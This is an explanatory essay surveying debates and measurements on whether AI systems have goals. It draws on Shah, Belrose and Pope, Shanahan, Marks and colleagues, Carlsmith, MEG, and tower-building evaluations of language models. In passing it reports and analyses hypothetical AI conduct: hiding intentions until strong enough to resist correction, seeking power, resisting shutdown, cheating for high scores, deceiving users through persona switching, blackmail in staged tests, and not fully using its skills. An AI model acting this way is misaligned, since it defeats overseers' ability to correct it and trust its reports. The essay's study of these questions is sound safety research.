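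Even if training favours simple solutions, that does not tell us whether an agent has learned a search circuit with a clear goal, because search may not be the only simple solution. Shah gives the example of an agent trained on mazes that contain no loops. The agent could solve every training maze by searching for a route to the exit, by following the left-hand wall, or by following the right-hand wall. In a maze with loops and an exit in the middle, an agent that searches for the exit will find it, but one that follows the outer wall can go round forever.

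A behavioural notion of an objective can cover everything a system would do. The objective is then a function that the system's choices maximise in every possible situation, apart from unfair ones, such as an adversary rewriting its internal numbers. If we allow any function at all, every system has an objective, because we can choose a function that gives the highest value to doing exactly what the system does. Such an objective is as useless for prediction as the one we considered for the tic-tac-toe table program. If we require the function to be simple, such as the number of paperclips in existence, it predicts a great deal, but Shah knows of no strong argument that deep learning must produce systems with such objectives.

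On the remaining behavioural notion, a system's objective is a function that explains its behaviour in training only, as when we say that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games, is trying to win at Go. Such a function is easy to find when training succeeds, but training behaviour underdetermines the function, so we cannot use it to predict what the system will do in a novel situation.

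Shah thinks all four failures have the same cause. A notion that was both probable and predictive would let us predict how future systems will generalise to novel situations, and nobody yet understands deep learning well enough to do that. He says he would not be shocked, though, if researchers could one day make these predictions with confidence, and he thinks that something between the strict and loose readings of search might be both probable and predictive.

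Both tests are matters of degree, which limits what the dilemma can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that an advanced system has a strict internal objective, and a 50% chance that a system with one would try to take power. Neither step would then be safe to assume, but together they would imply a 20% chance of an attempt. The dilemma is therefore a reason to be less confident that catastrophe will happen, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

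### How much confidence the arguments support

Shah concludes that the arguments are plausible enough to justify work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but that they do not justify the claim that people are doomed without it. He similarly told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default.

Shah reached this conclusion partly by examining arguments that predict behaviour directly. One such argument is that any powerful system must have clear concepts, which will continue to work in new situations. Shah accepts this, and expects GPT-3 to keep producing good spelling and grammar in almost any situation. But a system with a clear concept of manipulation could use it to protect people from propaganda or to persuade them to give the system more autonomy. We cannot predict which it will do just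 from knowing that the concept will carry over.

In 2025, Shah also argued from the length of training tasks, which he expected to last at most a week or a month when developers train systems by reinforcement. He said the natural prediction is a system that looks for ways to cheat to get a high score within that time. A plan to take over the world would normally serve a much longer-term goal. He does not think this rules out long-term goals, because habits learned on short tasks might extend to long ones. He had suggested in 2023 that this might happen because developers choose short tasks for their long-term results, as when a chief executive's daily work serves a company's success over years, and a system could come to care about the long-term results themselves.

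Some of Shah's readers thought he was asking too much. We predict people successfully by attributing goals to them, and people, like AI systems, have large neural networks that learned many tasks in varied surroundings. One reader asked whether Shah would also refuse to attribute goals to aliens who had landed in flying saucers the day before. Shah said he would. If we knew only that the aliens had done a certain thing, he would guess that they would continue to do it, but with much less certainty than the reader seemed to have. With people, we can rely on long experience of their behaviour and on our knowledge of our own minds.

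He added that taking goals too literally leads to bad predictions even about people. When we say that Alice wants to advance in her career, we do not mean that she will sacrifice everything else to it. If we could expect everyone who pursues an objective to seek power and eliminate rivals, we should expect every person to try to wipe out everyone else.

The reader proposed a harder case, in which a randomly chosen modern American is copied into a computer, run a thousand times faster than a human brain, and duplicated a billion times to do jobs throughout the economy. After a few years, the copies effectively run the world and could easily seize complete control. The reader's gut estimates were a 90% chance that they would do so and a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe. For an artificial neural network in the same position, the estimates rose to 98% and 95%. The reader cited the history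 of conquest and people's treatment of animals as cases where differences in values mattered most when one side held all the power.

Another participant doubted that anyone with human-like values would destroy a civilisation when sparing it required almost no sacrifice. The reader replied by citing factory farming. Shah thought the comparison had little bearing on AI risk. He agreed that an enslaved person would take over the world if that was the way to freedom, but said the usual argument about AI gives a different motive. Training might also make AI workers enjoy their tasks. The reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 15% to 95% as the mind becomes less human, and we have the least evidence about what the least human minds would want.

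A different reply accepts Shah's assessment of arguments about objectives but still defends a very high probability of catastrophe. On this argument, powerful AI will reshape the whole world, and people will have little ability to steer it because trial and error will fail for alignment. Engineers usually make technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If they cannot do that with AI, the argument goes, disaster is the default, whether or not the systems have goals in any strict sense. Ngo similarly allows in his report that AI systems could gain power without aiming at it, because people give it to them. Shah replied that he had left out the argument about trial and error because it does not depend on how systems generalise, and that a full estimate of the risk would need to include it.

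Whether this argument avoids the dispute about goals depends on why trial and error would fail. It might fail because a system behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction. The argument then relies again on predicting what the system would do with new powers, and Shah's demand for evidence applies to that prediction. But trial and error might also fail because people cannot tell good work from bad once it exceeds their understanding, or because the technology changes too quickly. Neither reason requires a system to have goals. The argument would then need evidence about how well people can check the work and how much time they will have.

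Shah expects people to notice many of the problems early enough to work on them. He told 80,000 Hours that safety methods must still carry over from systems too weak to take control to systems strong enough to do so, and that a system might hide its intentions until it is strong enough. But he thinks researchers can study the underlying difficulties, such as checking work that people cannot easily judge, before then. He also told AI Impacts that gradual development would probably let researchers correct systems as they went along.

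Ngo is less sure that there will be enough time. He told the podcast that people might have only months or years to experiment with AGI, which is not long to make such a new and powerful technology safe. However, he thinks AI systems might surpass people at research well before they surpass them at seeking power, because evolution made people good at gathering resources and fighting but relatively poor at mathematics and research. In that interval, AI systems could help with the work on alignment.

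## The view that talk of goals should be replaced

Shah would rather not say that an AI has an objective at all. He suggests predictions of the form "in training the AI has tended to do X, and in situation Y it will do Z, because of reason R".

Suppose an assistant that could only draft payments is now allowed to send them. Someone who thinks in terms of goals might predict that it will send each payment promptly because it wants suppliers to be paid on time. A prediction in Shah's form might be that it will send payments without asking for approval, because none of its training examples involved asking for approval. A colleague can check that reason by reading the examples, but it is much less clear how to check what the assistant wants.

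This form still leaves room for goals. R could be that the assistant searches for plans that get suppliers paid, if there is evidence of such a search. Shah talks about building AI that is "trying" to do what we want, but he uses the word to describe what he hopes developers will achieve, without claiming that they will. He thinks that people in AI safety usually mean something much stronger by "objective".

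A disadvantage of giving up talk of goals is that each direct prediction needs its own reason, whereas a single goal yields predictions for any number of situations. Where nobody can supply a reason, we have no prediction. Shah thinks this accurately reflects how little we know.

### Goals as summaries of habits

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) gives a theory of goals that supports this approach. Belrose and Pope criticise the argument that training will probably produce hidden power-seekers because so many different goals would lead to good behaviour in training. They think this argument assumes goal realism, the view that a goal is a separate part of the system that drives everything else. They defend goal reductionism instead, which holds that a network learns a large number of heuristics, each triggered by particular contexts. On this view,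 a goal is a description that people may find convenient for summing up the behaviour these heuristics produce.

Goal reductionists count Dennett as an ally because he also denies that there is a hidden fact about what a system really wants. But Dennett recommends using patterns in a system's behaviour to make predictions, and goal reductionism gives us a reason to be careful about that. If a goal is only a summary of habits, we can't use it to predict what the system will do where none of those habits apply, or where two of them conflict.

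One of their arguments is that a replaceable goal would make a system less efficient. The system would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it was needed for another, and it could not take shortcuts that work only for the present one. Training a whole network for a particular task usually gives better results than assembling it from reusable parts, so they don't expect training to produce a separate part that holds the goal.

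They also argue that an explicit goal inside a system might tell us little about its behaviour. Imagine a hospital planning system that works like this:

1. A language model proposes a number of plans for an operation.
2. A classifier, trained on past plans, estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit.
3. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

The classifier has learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the past. Belrose and Pope expect that, with a huge number of proposals to choose from, the system would find plans that exaggerate the safe features, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. Someone who thinks the system wants to avoid lawsuits might instead predict that it would blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery. Belrose and Pope don't expect this, because blackmail was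 not among the safe features.

The example depends on a classifier that judges plans by how closely they resemble old ones. Cancelling all surgery would prevent lawsuits over surgery, so a system that forecast and scored each plan's consequences might rate the blackmail highly. Belrose and Pope show that a system can have an internal objective without pursuing it in inventive ways. Whether a more capable system would do so depends on what its objective measures and how well it can foresee results.

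Their third argument uses an example about frogs from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He pointed out that where most small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies. Natural selection can't favour one over the other, and Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that he was wrong to assume the frog must have one precise aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that snap at the right things in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI.

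That answers Fodor, but to predict what the frog will do when a black dot isn't a fly, we need to know what triggers the snap. Similarly, to predict what an AI will do in a new situation, we need to know which behaviour from its training data the situation will elicit. If the data show people pursuing a goal, and the AI imitates them well, we can expect it to act as though it had a similar goal. But the data contain many contradictory patterns, and Belrose and Pope admit that nobody knows which will prevail in different kinds of unfamiliar situation. They nevertheless put the chance that AI systems will spontaneously start plotting against people at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is hard to reconcile with leaving that question open.

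### Characters and the networks that play them

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) offer another way to avoid attributing goals to the system itself. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, they argue that the beliefs and desires we attribute to a chatbot belong to a character, and that the language model producing the character has none. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. To turn it into a chatbot, developers begin the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, so that the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would say.

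For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might say that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe the model as playing a well-informed person in 2018, who would believe this.

The network does not have to settle on one character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, plays twenty questions with it, and then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. It never chose an object and only kept its answers consistent. (A model that writes private notes could choose one there.) Similarly, a conversation is usually consistent with many characters, and each new line rules some of them out.

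Predicting a chatbot on this account takes two steps. We work out which characters are likely to appear, and then what each would do:

P(action | text so far) = sum over characters of P(character | text so far) × P(action | character, text so far)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a helpful assistant would resist being shut down 0.1% of the time and a rogue AI from science fiction 60% of the time. These are the results for two situations:

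| Situation | Chance of the assistant | Chance of the rogue AI | Chance of resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | 98% | 2% | 1.3% |
| A situation that resembles a film plot | 80% | 20% | 12.1% |

The chance of resistance rises about ninefold, although neither character's desires have changed. Someone who understood the assistant perfectly but had studied nothing else would have missed nearly all of the risk.

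Only the second step uses the intentional stance in the ordinary way, because the first doesn't depend on what it would be rational for anyone to do. The rogue AI appears because the text so far resembles stories in the training data where such a character appears, not because producing it would help the network get something it wants. Predicting its appearance is closer to using the design stance, with training in place of a designer. We assume that the network continues text as it was trained to, and work out what that would produce here.

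*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays a bard. To predict the bard's reply to the queen, we have to consider what both characters believe and want. But the players also have their own desires, such as keeping up the pretence and having a good time. If the fire alarm rang, we would predict from Callum's desires that he would stop playing the bard. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model has nothing corresponding to Callum, so there is nobody who could decide to end the game.

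*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar comparison to criticise experiments in which models blackmail or deceive people in invented scenarios. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising in new situations, but this doesn't tell us how the actor will behave outside the fiction. The comparison is a good reason not to treat one character's conduct as the model's general tendency. It is less reassuring about safety, because a model, unlike an actor, is always playing some character. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can do real harm while playing a part.

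The second step can also be difficult. Even if we knew that a character wanted to survive, we would have to know what it considered itself to be. It might try to protect certain servers, the program running for all its users, or only the copy in the current conversation. It might also accept being switched off if someone could restore it later. More generally, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a language model's beliefs depend much more on context than an animal's or a person's, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

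### How training selects a character

Shanahan and colleagues confined their account to models that have only learned to predict text. Developers of commercial chatbots train them further on conversations, rewarding some replies and discouraging others. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to these chatbots. In their view, a network first learns to simulate many characters, and the later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They work with Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic.

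To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's reply in that context, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. For example, if the Assistant dislikes answering harmful requests, we can predict that it won't want developers to retrain it to answer them.

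Sometimes no character appears in a model's output. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, apparently because the message looked like part of a program. Knowing the Assistant's personality would not have helped predict this.

A system can also do something that none of the characters it plays would do. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the network to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked, so the system deceives its users without either character lying.

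A mechanism that switches between characters could even act as if it were pursuing a goal. If developers trained a chatbot to hold people's attention, it might learn to switch to whichever character the user found most engaging, even though no character had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple, and its apparent goal to be easy to guess from the training. They contrast this with two more extreme possibilities. In one, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that serves them, so we would also need the intentional stance to predict which character it plays. In the other, the network runs the Assistant as a computer's operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own.

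Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user was about to flip a coin and would give the model a probability puzzle if it landed heads, or a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's words, so it was not speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the same network before the later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. This result is hard to interpret because the network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into other voices. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased the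 later training, but they think this could happen.

Researchers can study which character a network plays without deciding what goals the network has. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a network that control a character's traits.

### The comparison with people

The reader who asked Shah about newly landed aliens thought it would be absurd to stop talking about people's goals, and Shah agreed that it would probably be bad advice. But he said that when someone tells him Alice is clearly trying to do X, he sometimes asks what she would do in a future situation, and the answer isn't X.

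The reader replied that everybody understands that human goals have exceptions, and that the argument for AI risk still works if we attribute goals with the same exceptions to AI. That depends on the exceptions. Most people who want a promotion would not kill a rival to get it, even if they were certain to escape punishment. If an AI's goals had exceptions like this, the argument would fail in the situations that matter.

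The reader also asked about octopuses that a cult had spent a century breeding for intelligence. Shah would not assume that they had goals either, but he noted that people could have learned a lot about them by observation, as we probably will about AI. Another participant doubted that an AI resembles a person just because it is a large neural network, since understanding one type of network often tells us little about another. A history of learning varied tasks in varied surroundings seemed to this participant a better basis for the comparison, and the reader tentatively agreed.

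If Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant is made largely from human characters, some of the experience and self-knowledge that Shah thinks we use to predict people also applies to chatbots. We can ask what a person with the Assistant's character would do. This gives us a reason to use the intentional stance on a chatbot that we would not have for the aliens, but only while the network keeps playing the same character.

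### Clean and messy goals

In a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power, Joe Carlsmith describes a range of possibilities between a separate goal and a collection of habits. In a system with clean goal-directedness, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so changing the goal would redirect all the system's abilities. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and the goals are hard to separate from the abilities.

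Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. People can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task, often reasonably well at the first attempt. But the same people may reach for a cookie without deciding to when they pass the jar, or follow the rule that honesty is the best policy without calculating whether honesty will benefit them. Messy goals do not stop people from seeking power, so they would not by themselves make an AI safe.

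He expects AI systems to rely more on explicit reasoning or on rules of thumb depending on the kind of work they do. Explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal is useful when a system has to deal with many kinds of obstacle, while rules of thumb are faster in familiar surroundings. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail badly in the cryptocurrency market. It would still be true there that she wants to make money, and we could still predict that she will try, but not that she will make the right trades.

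In a messy system, a goal may also be tied to particular abilities. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Bob has a strong reason to do well, but his compassion slows and distracts him, so Fred is probably better at the job. We therefore can't assume that an AI with an ulterior motive would do its training tasks as well as one that cared about the tasks themselves.

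Carlsmith also describes someone who will say only that a model is a policy that scores well in training, and who declines to predict what it will do elsewhere. For most of his report he assumes that AI systems will pursue goals competently in new situations, but he thinks this assumption may be one of the main mistakes in thinking about alignment. AlphaStar, an AI trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to many circumstances in ways that help it win, but it is brittle in others. To play well only as part of a long-term plan to gain power, it would have to be much more goal-directed than winning at StarCraft requires.

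## Measuring goal pursuit from behaviour

Even if a system's goals are messy, we can ask how well a particular goal predicts its behaviour, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure this. A good measure would let them compare systems, or notice that a new model pursues goals more persistently than the last one. For arguments about AI risk, it matters whether a high score in familiar situations is evidence about behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

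### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of model. A device model predicts a system's actions directly from its inputs, using a rule such as "if it is cold, start heating". An agent model starts from a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for it, with occasional mistakes. If the observer begins by giving the two kinds equal probability, Bayes' rule gives:

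P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over all the agents, or all the devices, that the observer considers possible.

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could want any one of the balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and whatever was in the square ahead. The experimenters chose the triangle's paths, and these are the odds that follow from their results:

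| The triangle's path | Better model | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. When every agent had to keep a single goal, the device model predicted this path better, by about a trillion to one. When agents could occasionally change goals, the agent model predicted it better, by an even larger margin. The path was the same in both cases, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of agents the observer allows for.

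Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which devices the observer allows for. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of them will be a planner with the right goal written into it. This program predicts whatever the agent model predicts, so the evidence can favour the agent model only by a limited margin, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a lower starting probability to programs that take a long time to run, which counts against such a planner.

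This method can classify a system as an agent even if the system does no planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a network that could play well without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But if somebody reversed the rules so that the winner lost, the network would presumably keep choosing moves that won under the old rules, like the table program in tic-tac-toe.

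### How much a goal improves on guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal's predictions with random guessing instead of with a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the improvement over a uniform guess that we get by assuming the system is a noisy optimiser of some utility function. For the tasks considered here, the formula is:

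MEG = max over β of E[ sum over decisions of ( log P_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

- d is the option the system chooses at a decision, s is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options.
- P_β(d | s) is the probability that the noisy optimiser would choose d. For a single decision, this is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the average utility of choosing d.
- β says how reliably the optimiser picks good options. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best.
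- log(1/n) is the score of a uniform guess.
- E is an average over the situations the system meets and the choices it makes in them.
- "Max over β" means that we use whichever level of reliability predicts the system best.

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and one choice between two options can contribute at most 1 bit. The noisy optimiser is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. MacDermott and colleagues chose it to avoid assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves that goal.

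Suppose a mouse can turn left or right, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse turns right 90% of the time. The noisy optimiser that predicts it best also reaches the cheese 90% of the time, so the score for "reach the cheese" is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

The score for "go right" is the same, because turning right achieves both goals in this maze. If the cheese is instead placed on the left or right at random and the mouse still turns right 90% of the time, it reaches the cheese in only half the trials, and no value of β makes the cheese goal predict its turns better than guessing.

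| Goal | Cheese always on the right | Cheese at random, mouse keeps turning right | Cheese at random, mouse follows it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Go right | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

We can't tell from the first column which of the other two will follow. The score therefore depends on which situations we sampled, even if the mouse stays the same.

Because MEG is an average, rare situations have little effect on it. If the cheese is on the left in one trial out of twenty, the mouse that ignores it still scores about 0.42 bits for "reach the cheese". Among an AI's ordinary tasks, a situation in which it could take power would be far rarer than one in twenty. The AI could behave completely differently there from what the goal predicts without noticeably lowering the score.

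MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure describes behaviour in the situations sampled and may not carry over to others. They add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in one choice at the start that leads them into different surroundings.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. The mouse that runs away is the perverse planner that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A minus sign could be added to the score when a system does worse than chance, but MacDermott and colleagues left the sign out for simplicity.

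When researchers don't know a system's goal, they can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. They must decide what those functions can depend on. If a function can depend on the system's own actions, any policy that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score, since we can give it the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little.

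They tested both versions of the measure in a small grid with a goal area, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. The agent always followed the best policy for reaching the goal area. As the area grew from one square to four, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between about 32 and 35. An agent whose goal included all four squares still went to the nearest ones, so it appeared to be pursuing only those.

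Relying on the best-fitting goal could mislead an observer predicting an agent's behaviour in a novel situation. If a wall blocked the nearest squares, an agent with the wider goal would go to the others, but the observer would not expect it to.

In another trial, the agent moved at random 10% of the time. The actual goal scored only 2.4, while the best-fitting goal scored 26.1. This is probably because the noisy optimiser rarely makes serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, whereas random moves can be harmful or harmless. So the correct goal can score poorly if we are wrong about the kinds of mistakes the system makes.

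One of their theorems concerns long-term goals. Suppose today's choices can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow. Then a system's score for the best-fitting goal about tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for the best-fitting goal about next week. So evidence of long-term goals can appear in short-term behaviour. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the system cares about next week, since it may care only about tomorrow.

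### Changing what the actions do

Another approach is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether it responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper contrasts this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what an agent trying to block the pipe would do, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

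They object that Orseau and colleagues' method looks only at what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock for an agent. The method also has difficulty with very simple choices. It favours treating a system as an agent when a goal gives a shorter description of its behaviour, and "always turn right" is already about as short as a description can be.

Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese should therefore choose right. We can change where the cheese usually is, or change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the opposite way. Here is what three different mice would choose once they had learned of the changes:

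| Ice | Cheese usually | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that wants the right-hand square | Mouse with a habit of choosing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually moves it as chosen | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Usually moves it as chosen | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Usually reverses it | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Usually reverses it | Left | Right | Left | Right |

All three mice make the same choice under the original conditions. Moving the cheese shows which mouse wants it, and changing the ice separates the mouse that wants the right-hand square from the mouse with the habit.

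Kenton and colleagues also describe how to find out what a system values for its own sake. We could hand out the cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, and then change the ice. A mouse that wants only cheese would no longer have a reason to respond, but a mouse that wants to be on the right would. We could also stop the mouse's choice from affecting where it goes. If it still turned left whenever the cheese moved left, it would not be choosing for the sake of the result, and might just be turning towards the smell.

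These tests work only if the system can find out about the changes. The mouse could learn from repeated trials, and the researchers would observe it once its behaviour had settled. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and goals if the researchers can alter every relevant relationship and the agents always respond in the best way for their goals. Whether AI systems satisfy the second assumption is a large part of what we want to know about them. We can check it for the changes we make, but for the proof to apply, it must hold for every change, including those we don't make.

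We could use the same method to test whether an AI would resist being switched off because resisting served its goal. We would compare cases where resisting would help it reach the goal with cases where it wouldn't. As with staged temptations, the AI would have to believe the difference was real.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, but that the policy and its training process together are one. A language model might be an exception, because it may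 adjust without more training if it is told in its prompt that an action now has a different effect.

For the argument about catastrophe, we would need evidence that the finished system itself can adapt when it gets new powers. The fact that training would have produced a different policy in other circumstances doesn't mean that the system will adapt.

MacDermott and colleagues criticise the procedure for requiring researchers to label some variables as fixed features of the situation that an agent could adapt to. Researchers can describe the same mouse with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are present. The procedure also gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a degree. But MacDermott and colleagues suggest that MEG might generalise better if researchers calculated it after interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use. We intervened this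 way in our example by moving the cheese.

### Willingness and ability

A language model may do badly at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They first tested the skills that a task required and then checked whether the model used them fully on the task itself. Their measure is:

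goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. One model could build a 17 cm tower but builds one of 16.5 cm, so it scores 0.75. A less skilled model could build at most 16 cm and does, so it scores 1 despite its shorter tower.

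In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure them as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%. The researchers set four tasks with three, four or five blocks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them
- divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible
- divide the blocks in the same way and also build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action would be replaced by a random one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear
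- do all of this without knowing the heights in advance

To work out how well a model could do on the first task, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated someone who made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of model, task and number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

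Models with high ability didn't always score highly. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The length of the conversation did not fully explain such failures, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

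Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its skills allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This is a small trend of the kind that Shah, a co-author of the study, had asked for. We can use a model's persistence on one task to predict how it will rank for persistence on another. But all the tasks involved blocks, and much stronger models have appeared since. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing the measure properly would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas.

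The measure covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to finish quickly might take few measurements because it was pursuing that goal instead. The measure also assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the main task. A model that also held back on the small tests would seem less capable than it was, so its score on the main task would be too high.

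*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addressed the problem of separating goals from ability by testing an agent's abilities first and then altering its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve another goal along the way. But its behaviour was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. This is a stronger test of whether goal pursuit carries over to new situations than repeating one task, though the results apply only to the changes tested. The study also used probes to look for information about the goal inside the network.

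### Objections to behavioural measures

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

MEG gives a score of zero in such cases because, as MacDermott and colleagues proved, a system can't score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That would be a serious problem if the score measured whether the mouse wants cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues describe it as the amount of evidence the behaviour provides, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The mouse's behaviour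 in an empty maze provides no evidence, but we could get some by putting the cheese back.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory handle some of these cases, because it accounts for what the system can do. But if nothing the mouse does makes any difference, the best result and the random result are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score.

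A more practical objection is that systems respond to one another. Suppose two mice are near the same cheese and one sees the other walk away. The second mouse may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To interpret its behaviour, the first mouse has to consider what the second thinks the first will do. Rajcic and Søgaard say the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows.

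Kenton and colleagues' procedure can handle some cases with several agents, but it fails when agents share a goal. In their example, a robot is trying to help a person get what they want, and the procedure classifies the two as a single agent. This significantly limits its use for AI systems that work with people or with copies of themselves.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is largely compatible with the views of the measures' inventors, who accept that the results depend on which variables researchers include. But once researchers have fixed the variables and the situations, how well a goal predicts the system's choices is still a matter of fact, as Dennett would insist.

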